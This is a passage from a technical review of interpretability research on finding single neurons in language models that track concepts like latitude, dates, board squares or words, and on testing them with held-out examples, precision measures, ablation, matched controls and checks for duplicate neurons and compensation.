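A correlation of 0.77 also doesn't show that a neuron follows dates year by year. If the release dates were spread evenly between 1950 and 2020, a neuron that took one value before 1985 and another afterwards would have a correlation of 0.87 with the date.

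Gurnee and Tegmark describe trained probes as an approximate upper bound on how well a model represents space and time, and single neurons as a lower bound. A probe can combine thousands of coordinates in whatever way best fits the labels, including ways the model never uses. A single neuron will probably capture less than the model represents, because Gurnee and Tegmark expect most features to be spread over many neurons in superposition. For release dates in the 7B model, the two are fairly close. The probe's R² of 0.788 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, and the neuron's correlation is 0.77. The neuron's figure is probably a rank correlation, so the comparison is rough.

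The lower bound holds only if the neuron responds to the date itself. A neuron that responds to a style of music could also correlate strongly with release date, but it would be poor evidence that the model represents dates.

### Pinning a time neuron

To test whether L19.3610 affects the model's predictions, Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B prompts about a famous song, a film and a book. Each prompt named the work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token is the digit for the decade. They fixed the neuron's activation at one value on every token of the prompt, repeated this for a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. In all three cases, changing this one activation was enough to change the predicted decade.

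This is the study's best evidence that the weight search can find a neuron that causally affects the property it was searching for. The search used only the model's weights and a probe trained on titles, so it could have found a neuron with no effect on the digits of a date.

For comparison, Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer, numbers 0 to 8, which they call random. Neuron numbering is arbitrary, so this is a reasonable way to choose them, but nine is a small sample. Even if a quarter of the layer's neurons could change the decade, nine random ones would all fail to do so about 8% of the time.

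Pinning the neuron on every token also leaves its role unclear. The neuron may help the model retrieve a song's release date as it processes the title, or it may only make the digits of later or earlier years more likely at the end of the prompt. Pinning it only on the title, and then only on the last token, would help distinguish these two roles.

### Ablating space and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also set four neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero, one at a time, and ran the model on Wikipedia articles about places and entertainment. For each neuron, they list the ten contexts in which the loss increased most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token.

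| Neuron | What the ten missing tokens were | Context with the largest increase | Correct token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | Seven climate codes, two temperatures and a month | A town with a "tropical savanna climate (Köppen" | Aw | 2.11 |
| L20.7423 (space) | Eight names of Europe or parts of it, two digits of years | Mount Etna, "one of the tallest active volcanoes in" | Europe | 1.97 |
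| L18.9387 (time) | Nine titles and one person's name | A single released in June 1993, from the album | He | 2.25 |
| L19.3610 (time) | Seven titles, two digits of years and one person's name | A debut album called "Louder" | ! | 1.08 |

An increase of 2.11 means the probability of the correct token fell to about an eighth of its original value, and an increase of 1.08 means it fell to about a third. These are large effects for one neuron out of 352,256.

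The contexts don't closely match the neurons' labels. All ten contexts for L20.7573 are about climate. Aw is the Köppen climate code for tropical savanna. In most of these contexts, the text has already described the climate, so the model could infer the code without information about the place's location. The neuron may therefore respond to tropical climates, which would also make it correlate strongly with latitude.

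The time neurons have a similar problem. Seven of the ten contexts for L18.9387 mention a year from 1991 to 1993, but none of the missing tokens is part of a date. The model may use the neuron's information about the period to choose between possible titles, or the neuron may respond to pop and country music of the early 1990s. For L19.3610, the neuron that changed the decade in the pinning test, only two of the missing tokens are digits of a year. One completes the dates of the *Carry On* films and the other completes the date of a mixtape.

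These lists also show only the most extreme cases. Any neuron that affects the output has ten worst contexts, and they will often share a theme. Gurnee and Tegmark do not give the average change in loss over all text, or lists for neurons that did not match a probe. Without these, we can't tell whether the four neurons matter more for geography and dates than other neurons in the same layers, or whether they affect more than a tiny share of predictions.

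In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the study's results but objected that a correlation with space or time is not a causal model of the world. The pinning test partly answers this objection by showing that a neuron related to dates affects what Llama-2 predicts. It doesn't show that Llama-2 can reason with its representation of time, for example by working out whether two people could have met. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjecture that these representations are part of a larger causal model.

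### Coordinates or countries

The effects of ablating L20.7423 are relevant to an objection Gurnee and Tegmark raised against their own probes, that a latitude probe might only add up yes-or-no features for countries. In their test with withheld countries, the probe tended to place each country in the right direction from other places but in the wrong absolute position. They took this as weak evidence that the model has learned its own map and the probe memorises how to convert it into degrees. For historical figures, withholding a whole century raised the 70B model's error only from 0.115 to 0.119.

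Later work makes the objection look stronger. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reproduced the Llama-2-7B probe with an R² of 0.87. Simply predicting the average coordinates of each place's country gave an R² of about 0.96, higher than the 70B model's probe achieved. A high R² on this dataset is therefore not evidence of anything finer than countries. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated at only 0.35 with the true latitudes and 0.23 with the true longitudes. When Barenholtz withheld entire continents, the predictions were worse than guessing the average position.

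The results for historical figures were similar. Knowing only the century in which someone died was enough for an R² of nearly 1, and within a century the Llama-2-7B probe could hardly put people in order. (The release dates of songs, films and books were not part of this analysis, and they cover only 70 years, so it says less about L19.3610.)

Much of this information is available from simple word statistics. Barenholtz represented each name by averaging fixed word vectors, which older methods learn from the words that tend to appear near each other. Probes on these averages explained 50–59% of the variance in the coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If two names occur together at a rate that depends only on the distance between their places or dates, the word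 vectors vary like waves across space or time. A linear probe can add these waves together to recover the coordinate, and each additional wave makes the result more precise.

*Position* (2024), a critique of claims about artificial general intelligence, mixed noisy coordinates from Gurnee and Tegmark's world dataset with many random features and passed the result through a random projection. A linear probe could still partly recover the true coordinates, even though the projection had learned nothing. If a model's input contains hints about location, a probe may therefore find them whether or not training has organised them into a map.

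A neuron that matches the probe is evidence against the simplest version of this objection. If the model had only separate features for countries, only the probe would weight them by latitude and add them up, and we would have no particular reason to expect a neuron's weights to align with that sum.

But a neuron for a large region could match the probe too. Suppose a model has 200 country features at right angles to each other, and the latitude direction adds them up, weighting each by the country's distance north of the average. Suppose also that these distances have a standard deviation of 24 degrees and that the 45 European countries are on average 30 degrees north of the mean. A neuron that adds up the European features equally, and so only detects Europe, has a cosine with the latitude direction of

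(30 / 24) × √(45 / 200) ≈ 0.59

This is far above chance, although the neuron can't distinguish Norway from Spain. L20.7423 could be such a neuron, since removing it mostly harmed the prediction of words such as "Europe". Researchers could test this by recording its activation on places within Europe and checking whether it changes with latitude or longitude.

Such a neuron would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's conjecture that the model represents space with a hierarchical mesh. In this mesh, a place is a combination of nearby reference points, with coarse points for large regions and finer ones for smaller areas. A Europe neuron would be one of the coarse points. It would still represent space, but this is a weaker claim than saying that it encodes a coordinate.

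Barenholtz's results also suggest a better probe direction to compare neurons with. After he removed everything in the activations that could be linearly predicted from country membership, a new probe ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2-7B therefore contains location information finer than country, which the ordinary probe mostly doesn't use because sorting places by country reduces its error far more. A neuron that matched the new probe would be much harder to explain as a country or region detector. Barenholtz did not look at neurons, so this is untested.

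### Board squares in Othello-GPT

In a board game, the moves determine the correct state of the board, whereas it is hard to say exactly what a language model should represent about a city's location. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. Researchers train Othello-GPT, a small transformer, on lists of moves to predict the next legal move, without giving it the board state.

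In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Othello-GPT with eight layers and 512 dimensions on games of random legal moves. At every layer, they fitted probes for whether each square was empty, held a disc of the player about to move, or held an opponent's disc. Neel Nanda had earlier shown that linear probes can read the board when the labels are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. The labels also matter for a weight search, because a neuron for "my disc" responds to black discs on one turn and white discs on the next, so its weights would not match a probe for black.

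For each square, Du and colleagues then compared the "my disc" direction with the weights of every MLP neuron in the same layer and counted the neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.2. They mainly present results for the input weights and report similar results for the output weights.

Du and colleagues show the counts as heat maps of the board, without totals. The matches were scattered across the board in every layer, with no clear pattern, but the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the same model concentrated on corners and edges in layer 1 and shifted towards the central squares in layers 2 and 4. They conclude that sparse autoencoders give a clearer picture of what each layer learns. That may be true, but the two maps measure different things. The autoencoder map shows the number of features that classify each square well, while the neuron map shows the number of weights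 that point in roughly the right direction. A model that has to track all 64 squares might also be expected to have matching neurons all over the board.

The threshold of 0.2 needs a baseline too. Random vectors in 512 dimensions have cosines with a standard deviation of 0.044, so 0.2 is 4.5 standard deviations from zero. If each layer has the usual 2,048 neurons, it has 131,072 neuron-square pairs, and fewer than one should exceed 0.2 by chance. But if the weights and probe directions lie mostly within 128 of the 512 dimensions, about 1,500 pairs in each layer would exceed 0.2 by chance. Probes trained on shuffled labels would show which estimate is closer. Du and colleagues report no such baseline, and they did not ablate the matching neurons to see whether the model's moves changed.

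### Concept vectors in Llama 3.1

Searches can also start from a direction that nobody trained a probe to find. Davies, Iacovides and Mandic (2024), in *Targeted Angular Reversal of Weights (TARS) for Knowledge Removal*, did this in order to delete concepts from Llama 3.1 8B. Their method has four steps:

1. Write a long description of the concept without naming it, ending with a phrase such as "This is a description of", and take the model's final hidden state at the last token.
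2. Add random noise to this vector many times, keep the noisy copies that make the model predict the concept's name with at least 95% probability, and average them. For Sherlock Holmes, this took 25,000 batches of 450 copies.
3. Compute the cosine between the averaged vector and all 917,504 gate and up vectors in the model.
4. Replace the best-matching vectors with the averaged vector, rescaled and pointing the opposite way.

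Few edits were needed. One edit reduced the probability of "Sherlock" after a description of the detective from 0.41 to 0.00. Four edits reduced the probability of Saturn from 0.77 to 0.00, and three reduced that of Voldemort from 0.19 to 0.00. The model also lost the ability to describe these subjects when given their names, and said that someone called "Thomas Jeffserson Hanks" wrote Sherlock Holmes. One edit for "dog", using an English description, also reduced the probability of the French and German words to 0.00.

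Removing a concept changed the model's predictions on other text only slightly. Davies and colleagues removed five concepts and measured the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The median was 0.0015 on general Wikipedia text, compared with 0.09 on the article about dogs and 0.89 on the one about Sherlock Holmes.

These effects are impressive for a search based only on cosines, but they don't show that the edited neuron stored the concept. Reversing a gated neuron's gate vector closes the gate when the concept is present, which is similar to ablating the neuron on those texts. Reversing the up vector can have a larger effect than ablation, because when the gate is open, the concept now makes the activation strongly negative and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream. If that vector promotes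 the word "Sherlock", the edited neuron suppresses the word, whose probability could fall to zero even if the original neuron contributed little.

Two controls would help separate these explanations, but Davies and colleagues report neither. One is to set the matched neuron's activation to zero without changing its weights. The other is to write the same reversed vector into other neurons in the layer.

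### Token vectors in Llama 3.1

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, simplified the search by using the model's own output vectors. The last matrix in a language model, the language-model head, has one vector for each token. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream. Davies applied this matrix to the up vectors of all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, as if each were a final residual stream. This gave each neuron a probability for every token. To find a neuron for "dog", he scored each neuron by dividing its probability for "dog" by the average of its 100 highest token probabilities. The whole calculation took less than eight seconds on one graphics card.

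The clearest match for "dog" was neuron 1,442 in layer 26, whose up vector also scored highly with "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. The clearest match for "California" was neuron 313 in layer 32, which also matched Sacramento and LA. Davies then clamped each neuron's output to values between −500 and 500. The probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" rose from zero at strongly negative values to more than 0.9 at strongly positive ones. Clamping the same neuron at 145 in the version fine-tuned to follow instructions made every answer about favourite animals a dog.

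The California neuron worked the other way round. Setting it to a strongly *negative* value raised the probability of "California" after "I live in" to almost 1, a result Davies calls curious. We would expect this from a gated neuron that weakens the concept it reads, because making its activation negative strengthens the concept instead. Gerstner and Schütze found such neurons mostly in the last few layers, and layer 32 is the last layer of this model. If this explanation is right, the neuron may normally make the model less likely to say "California". If Davies clamped only the output of the up vector, Swish could instead have reversed the sign, because it is slightly negative when the gate is closed. Comparing the neuron's up and output vectors would show which explanation is right.

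Davies does not say how large these neurons' outputs are on ordinary text, and he did not clamp other neurons for comparison. Values as large as 500 may be far outside the normal range. If so, the tests show what the neurons can do when clamped but not what they usually do.

The search gave fairly stable labels, with the same top token in the base and fine-tuned models for 75.4% of neurons. The search did less well on rarer concepts. The best match for "Dumbledore" was a neuron for wizards in general, and clamping it made the model talk about wizards but not Dumbledore. Davies also notes that the method has trouble with concepts that span several tokens and that he had not tried it on larger models.

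Unlike training a probe, searching with token vectors requires no labelled data, but it can only look for words. The output vector for the word "latitude" promotes that word and has no obvious connection with how far north a city is. Searching for a quantity still requires a probe or another way to find its direction.

### Later studies of newer models

Nobody seems to have published a replication of Gurnee and Tegmark's neuron search on a newer language model, though attempts may exist in blog posts or code repositories. The closest later studies choose neurons or features by how they respond to text instead of by their weights.

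*The Other Mind* (2025) looked for neurons that prefer years in ten open models and found them mainly in the middle and later layers. For each year from 1525 to 2524, the researchers averaged the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the strongest preference. The average was lowest at one point in time and rose towards the distant past and future. A neuron with this pattern activates more strongly the further a year is from a reference date. Its weights needn't match a linear probe for the date, so the weight search could easily miss it.

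*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) examined how models including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B respond to people, places and events from particular years between 2015 and 2024. It used transcoders, separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with a large set of rarely active features. The results therefore describe those features, not the models' own neurons.

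*From Text to Space* (2025) tested single units in Llama-3.1-8B on a simpler space, a grid of 25 cells that an agent moves through. The researchers described the grid in several formats and looked for units that tracked whether the agent was in a particular cell. They found none that did so in every format.

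## Testing whether a candidate neuron carries and uses the concept

A neuron that matches a latitude probe may track latitude, respond to warm climates or never activate on place names. Researchers therefore have to check whether a candidate's activation follows the concept, and then whether the model's output depends on that activation. Starting with the checks that take the least work eliminates weak candidates early.

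### Recording activations on new examples

The first step is to record the neuron's activation on examples that were not used to find it. In a Llama model, the recorded value should be the full gated activation, because projecting the residual stream onto the neuron's weights may not show that the gate is closed.

New examples matter because a search picks the best of a very large number of neurons. Suppose none of the 352,256 neurons in Llama-2-7B had anything to do with latitude, and a researcher picked the one that correlated best with the latitudes of 1,000 places. By luck alone, its correlation would be about

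√(2 ln(2 × 352,256) / 1,000) ≈ 0.16

On another 1,000 places, the same neuron's correlation would usually be within 0.06 of zero.

A neuron may also respond to a few famous names instead of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues used each name at most three times in their datasets about people, so no single name could influence the result much.

For properties of whole passages, such as language, "Finding Neurons in a Haystack" trained probes on activations averaged over each passage. An average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns, so the paper also recorded the activation on every token. One neuron in Pythia 1B turned out to be active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages.

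### Negatives that resemble the concept

The Go comparison is convincing because the word stays the same and only the context changes. A good test set contains many negatives like this, which lack the concept but share its surface features. For each two-word phrase, such as "social security", Gurnee and colleagues combined 2,000 passages ending in the phrase with 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word.

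A similar test would help with the Llama-2 neuron that matched a linear probe for location but mostly affected climate codes. Quito and Belém are both within two degrees of the equator, but Quito is cool because it is high in the Andes, while Belém is hot. A neuron for latitude should respond about equally to both cities, and a neuron for tropical climates should respond more strongly to Belém.

The positive examples need variety too. The language data came entirely from European Parliament proceedings, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their probes could have picked up a style or topic. A neuron that responded only to French parliamentary speeches would have passed the test.

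### Precision and recall

The next step is to choose a threshold above which the neuron counts as active, and to calculate precision and recall on the new examples. Two neurons in Pythia 6.9B show how the two measures can correct a label:

- A probe for passive verbs selected a neuron with high recall and low precision. It was active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles that describe a noun.
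- A probe for verbs in general selected a neuron with high precision and low recall. It was active on most verbs, especially infinitives, but not on passive ones.

The first neuron responds to something broader than its label and the second to something narrower. Neither matches a standard grammatical category.

Low precision can also mean that a neuron is polysemantic. All the neurons for two-word phrases had higher recall than precision and responded to many unrelated phrases. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to read the false positives and judge whether they have anything in common.

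Precision also depends on how common the concept is in the test set. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified arXiv paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95. But when they counted its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

This can happen because random negatives contain very few section titles. If r is the neuron's recall, f is the share of negatives on which it is active, and π is the share of positives in the data, then

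precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Suppose the neuron is active on 95% of title tokens and 0.2% of other tokens. In a test set where half the tokens are from titles, its precision is 0.998 and its F1 score is 0.97. In ordinary text where one token in 1,000 is from a title, its precision is 0.32. A researcher can avoid overestimating the neuron's precision by adding section titles to the negatives or by counting activations in natural text.

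### Reading activations across a broad corpus

Hard negatives cover only the alternatives a researcher has thought of. Many neurons for two-word phrases distinguished their phrase almost perfectly from passages that shared one of its words. Gurnee and colleagues discovered the other phrases that activated these neurons only when they ran the neurons on a much wider range of text.

Oikarinen and Weng found that the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can account for very little of what it does. They set each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero and measured how much the accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 31%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at its highest activations and to dog-like animals at lower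 ones. The percentages could be quite different in a language model, but it is still a good idea to sample passages from the neuron's whole range of activations instead of reading only those that activate it most strongly.

Another option is to calculate the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that seemed to identify athletes in particular sports. Most responded to words about the sport in general, and the ice hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

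A corpus of any size can miss a neuron's rare second meaning. If the neuron also responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample of one million tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing it.

### What the output weights promote

A neuron's output weights show which words it makes more or less likely when it is active. If u_t is the language-model head's vector for token t, the neuron changes that token's score by about

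a × (w_out · u_t)

This ignores the final normalisation step and anything that later layers do with the neuron's output.

Gurnee and colleagues used this calculation to check neurons active on punctuation at the end of sentences. As expected, the neurons raised the probability of most capitalised tokens, particularly words such as "Finally" and "However", and lowered that of most lowercase ones. But they also raised the probability of a few lowercase words such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help complete web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

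A neuron can also act mainly through later layers, in which case its output weights may not promote any recognisable words. Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied a neuron for German text in Pythia 70M that directly promoted common German tokens. It also influenced later neurons that recognise German word sequences and are active only when the German neuron is. A latitude neuron in the middle of Llama-2 could act only through later neurons, so the lack of an obvious pattern in its output weights would not be strong evidence against it.

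### Ablating and pinning the neuron

To find out whether the model uses the neuron, researchers have to change its activation and observe the output. A probe can be a poor guide to the result. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) ablated individual sparse autoencoder features. Among the features that changed the output, a linear probe correctly predicted the direction of the change in only 17–35% of cases, which is worse than guessing, while gradient estimates were right in 91–97%.

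Gurnee and colleagues studied context neurons, which respond to a language, a programming language or a type of document. When they set these neurons to zero on every token, the loss rose on text of the relevant kind and hardly changed on other text, so the model seems to use these neurons for the contexts that activate them.

Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B. If the loss was 3 to begin with, an 8% increase would typically lower the probability of the correct token by about a fifth.

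Gurnee and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the model. The larger model has 43 times as many neurons and the effect was 40 times smaller, so each neuron may contribute less. But two neurons are too few to establish a trend, and the neuron in the larger model appears to respond to US patent documents rather than French.

The German neuron gives clearer evidence that a neuron can carry a concept before the model relies on it. Quirke and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia 70M, which are copies saved at regular points in training. By checkpoint 13, the neuron already distinguished German from English with an F1 score of 0.9, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%. By checkpoint 100, ablating it raised that loss by more than 10%.

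They also found 229 neurons that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss when ablated, although many detected German only briefly.

### Choosing the value

Zero is often a poor value for an ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is usually 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. Fixing it at 4 removes the difference, but fixing it at 0 also pushes it well below its usual value for false statements, whether the statement is true or false.

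Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put such changes on a common scale. They pair each statement with a nearly identical one of the opposite kind and define

dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

Here a is the neuron's normal activation, a′ is its activation on the paired statement, m is the average of the two, and v is the value the researcher sets the neuron to. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 swaps their activations. In the example, zero ablation is a dose of −4 on true statements and +4 on false ones, so it reverses the signal on true statements and makes it four times as strong on false ones.

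Quirke and colleagues dealt with this problem by fixing the German neuron at its average activation on English text. Ahmad and colleagues had four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters classify statements as true or false, and swapped activations between paired statements. Swapping the activations of just one or two neurons reduced the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers by 53–57%.

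A single neuron in Llama-3-8B had this effect. Ahmad and colleagues first noticed such neurons because their activations separated true statements from false ones especially sharply. The Llama neuron's output weights also promote "true" and "yes" and suppress "false", so all three kinds of evidence agree. It is less clear whether the neuron represents truth itself or only the answer the model is about to give.

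### Matched controls

Changing any neuron can affect the output a little, so researchers need to compare the candidate with random neurons. These controls should come from the same layer and add a similar amount to the residual stream on the test text. A simple measure is the average of |a| multiplied by the length of w_out. Otherwise, the candidate may have a larger effect just because it is active on the text. For example, most random neurons might be almost inactive on French text, so ablating them would change very little.

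If the candidate is no different from 99 matched controls, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect. With nine controls, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's pinning test, this chance is 1 in 10.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested earlier claims that a handful of neurons predict and cause hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Setting nine such neurons in Gemma 3 4B to zero lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, a statistically significant drop that they see as support for the causal claim.

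But the accuracy they report for random neurons from the same layers is 48.2%. If this comes from the same kind of ablation, ablating random neurons accounts for 1.4 points of the 2.4-percentage-point drop. The significance test compared the selected neurons with the unmodified model, so it doesn't show that the selected neurons matter more than random ones. Doubling the selected neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. If these neurons controlled hallucination, we would expect zeroing and doubling them to have opposite effects.

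The choice of which output to measure also matters. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) copied neuron activations from AI-written text into the model's run on human-written text, and vice versa, to test whether the neurons are enough to produce a result and whether they are necessary for it. But the result it measured was the prediction of a probe trained on those neurons, so the experiment doesn't show that BERT itself uses them. For a latitude neuron, the output should be text the model generates about places.

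*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a study of a model for particle physics, sets a sensible standard. It counts a feature as causal for a particular output only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the effects of matched controls and is specific to the concept.

### When ablation changes almost nothing

The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for facts about people did not meet this standard, since ablating them one at a time hardly changed the model's answers. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, single neurons' activations on a person's surname indicated the person's gender or whether they were alive. For the ablation test, the researchers gave models a few worked examples and asked them to classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive. They give no figures for the result, so it is hard to say how small an effect the test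 could have detected.

Their two explanations were that the neurons only respond to a fact computed earlier, or that other neurons duplicate them. A third possibility, from research on the effects of ablation, is that later layers compensate for the loss. Ablating groups of neurons can help distinguish these explanations.

| Explanation | Ablate the neuron and its duplicates | Ablate the neuron but hold the suspected compensators at their normal activations |
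|---|---|---|
| The neuron only responds to the fact | Little effect | Little effect |
| Other neurons duplicate it | Large effect | Little effect |
| Later layers compensate | Little effect, if compensation is strong | Large effect |

More than one explanation can be true at once, in which case it may be necessary to combine the two tests.

### Duplicate neurons

Suppose three neurons each add 1 to a signal for "female", and later layers respond in the same way to any total above 0.5. Ablating one neuron leaves a total of 2, so the model's answer stays the same, but ablating all three reduces the total to 0 and changes the answer.

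Duplicates seem to be common. Cavus and colleagues trained sparse probes for hallucination on three sets of questions. The probes selected 22 neurons in total, and 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. When the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data, two selections shared on average only 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either.

Correlated activations are good for finding possible duplicates, but two neurons can respond to the same thing and write different vectors to the residual stream. The best candidates for the group also have similar output weights, because such neurons can most easily replace one another.

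Ablating a group of neurons needs its own controls. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), a study of hallucination detection, compared each selected group with 250 random groups that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Probes on a few hundred random neurons recovered much of the signal. A large random group may therefore carry the concept, and ablating it could have a noticeable effect, so it is best to start with a small group. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing interventions on small groups requires accounting for interactions between neurons, so adding up the effects of separate ablations is not enough.

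If ablating the group has little effect, the model may be getting the fact by another route. Researchers can test this by replacing the residual stream for a man's name, just before the neuron's layer, with the stream for a woman's name, while keeping the candidate and its duplicates at their original activations. If the model's answer still changes, it doesn't depend on those neurons. Another route seems quite plausible for gender, because a first name often indicates it before the model reaches the surname.

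### Compensation in later layers

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could be expected to encourage backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined individual neurons in the last MLP layer after ablating an attention head. In most of the models shown, the neurons that compensated most had been pushing the output away from the correct answer before the ablation. Ablating the head weakened this push, which offset part of the ablation's effect.

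Ahmad and colleagues argue that all compensation comes from later units that always oppose the earlier signal in proportion to its strength, rather than switching on in response to damage. For example, if a neuron adds 3 to an answer's score and a later neuron subtracts a third of that, the net contribution is 2. Ablating the first neuron removes both effects, so the score falls by only 2, even though the neuron was adding 3.

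Of 81 later units tested, including neurons and individual directions in the attention and MLP weights, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the dose, and 52 of those 68 opposed the original signal. But the units were chosen because their output weights promote or suppress words about truth, so opposition may be less common elsewhere. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* also found small changes spread across many neurons, which suggests there may be other mechanisms.

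The weight search can help find the compensators. Ahmad and colleagues compared the output vector of each original neuron with the vectors that later units use to read the residual stream. Units with a closer match tended to respond more strongly (rank correlation 0.73). A researcher could therefore repeat the search with the candidate's output vector in place of the probe direction, and hold the best-matching later neurons at their normal activations during the ablation.

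It is still uncertain whether compensation explains the failed ablations of neurons for gender and occupation. Much of the research on compensation concerns attention layers and heads, and Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task, with a single-token answer.

### Removing directions from a medical model

Researchers can also ablate a direction in the residual stream. If d is a vector of length 1, they replace each activation vector x with

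x − (d · x)d

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, shows that the result can easily mislead. Liu sorted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's wrong answers to medical exam questions into three kinds: missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and "overthinking". In cases of overthinking, the model got the question right in at least six of ten attempts but wrong in the attempt being studied.

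A linear classifier trained on the model's activations could distinguish the three kinds of error with 51.4% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Liu then removed three directions from the activations, each the difference between the average activations for correct answers and for one kind of error. The classifier's accuracy fell to 25.8%, while removing random directions had no effect.

Liu had calculated these three directions from the same examples used to test the classifier, so the result doesn't show that the information lies along them. When Liu calculated them from one part of the data and tested on another, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, so the classifier could still find the information elsewhere in the activations.

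A result below chance is a warning sign. Removing differences in means can give all three kinds of error the same average across the whole sample. If one kind then averages 0.1 above that shared value in the four fifths of the data used for training, it must average 0.4 below it in the remaining fifth. A classifier that learns the positive difference will tend to get the remaining examples wrong. This may be why accuracy fell so far, although Liu attributes the drop more generally to overfitting. Researchers who ablate neurons can avoid the problem by choosing the neurons on one set of examples and testing them on another.

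Even a drop under cross-validation would show only that the classifier needed those directions. To test the model itself, Liu removed the overthinking direction while the model answered 1,273 exam questions. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The overthinking direction therefore affects the model's answers.

Removing a direction associated with errors made the model less accurate, and 29 ways of steering along such directions failed to improve it reliably. Liu suggests that the overthinking direction overlaps with information the model needs to answer medical questions in general. Ablating a neuron could mislead researchers in a similar way. If ablating a supposed latitude neuron makes a model worse at placing cities north or south of each other, researchers should also check whether the model can still name the cities'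 countries and languages.

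## Concepts that no single neuron tracks

Sometimes a linear probe detects a concept well, but the weight search finds no close match and even the best single neuron is a poor classifier. The concept may depend on several neurons that also respond to other things, or it may consist of simpler concepts that have their own neurons.

### Phrases that share neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that track each of 21 compound words, whose meanings differ from those of their parts. For "social security", they found three neurons in one layer that were active on the phrase and mostly inactive when only one of its two words appeared. All three were polysemantic, and some unrelated inputs activated them more strongly than "social security" did, so no threshold on a single neuron could isolate the phrase. But the sum of the three activations separated it almost perfectly from every other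 combination of tokens they observed.

Suppose "social security" gives each of the three neurons an activation of 2, while an unrelated phrase activates only one of them, at 3. The unrelated phrase has the higher activation on that neuron, but the sum over all three neurons is 6 for "social security" and 3 for the unrelated phrase, so a threshold of 4.5 on the sum classifies both correctly.

A layer can store far more phrases this way than it has neurons. Suppose each phrase activates three neurons equally, and no two phrases have more than one neuron in common. A wrong phrase then produces at most a third of the correct sum. Each phrase uses three pairs of neurons, and no two phrases share a pair, so n neurons can store about n(n − 1)/6 phrases. For the 8,192 neurons in one layer of Pythia 1B, that is about 11 million phrases. Each neuron would respond to about 4,000 of them.

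This works because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference between features that share neurons. In alternating interference, one feature is present and could be mistaken for another. In simultaneous interference, both are present and could be mistaken for a single feature at double strength. Simultaneous interference is much harder for a nonlinearity to remove, and two-word phrases never cause it. Gurnee and colleagues also argue that continuous quantities suffer more from interference, because a small true value looks like leakage from another feature. If so, a model would benefit more from dedicating neurons to latitude than to a phrase.

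They also looked for traces of superposition in the weights. In a simple model, they placed n mutually exclusive features evenly around a circle of radius α and recovered them with ReLU neurons that have bias b. Exact recovery requires

α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n)

Going from 5 features to 100 raises α from 1.2 to 22.5 and lowers b from −0.45 to −506. Crowded features therefore need large input weights and strongly negative biases. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the early layers of the Pythia models, and suggest that the first quarter of MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the simple model has as many neurons as features and something else could produce the same weights. The check also can't be used on Llama models, because their neurons have no biases.

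### Concepts made of other concepts

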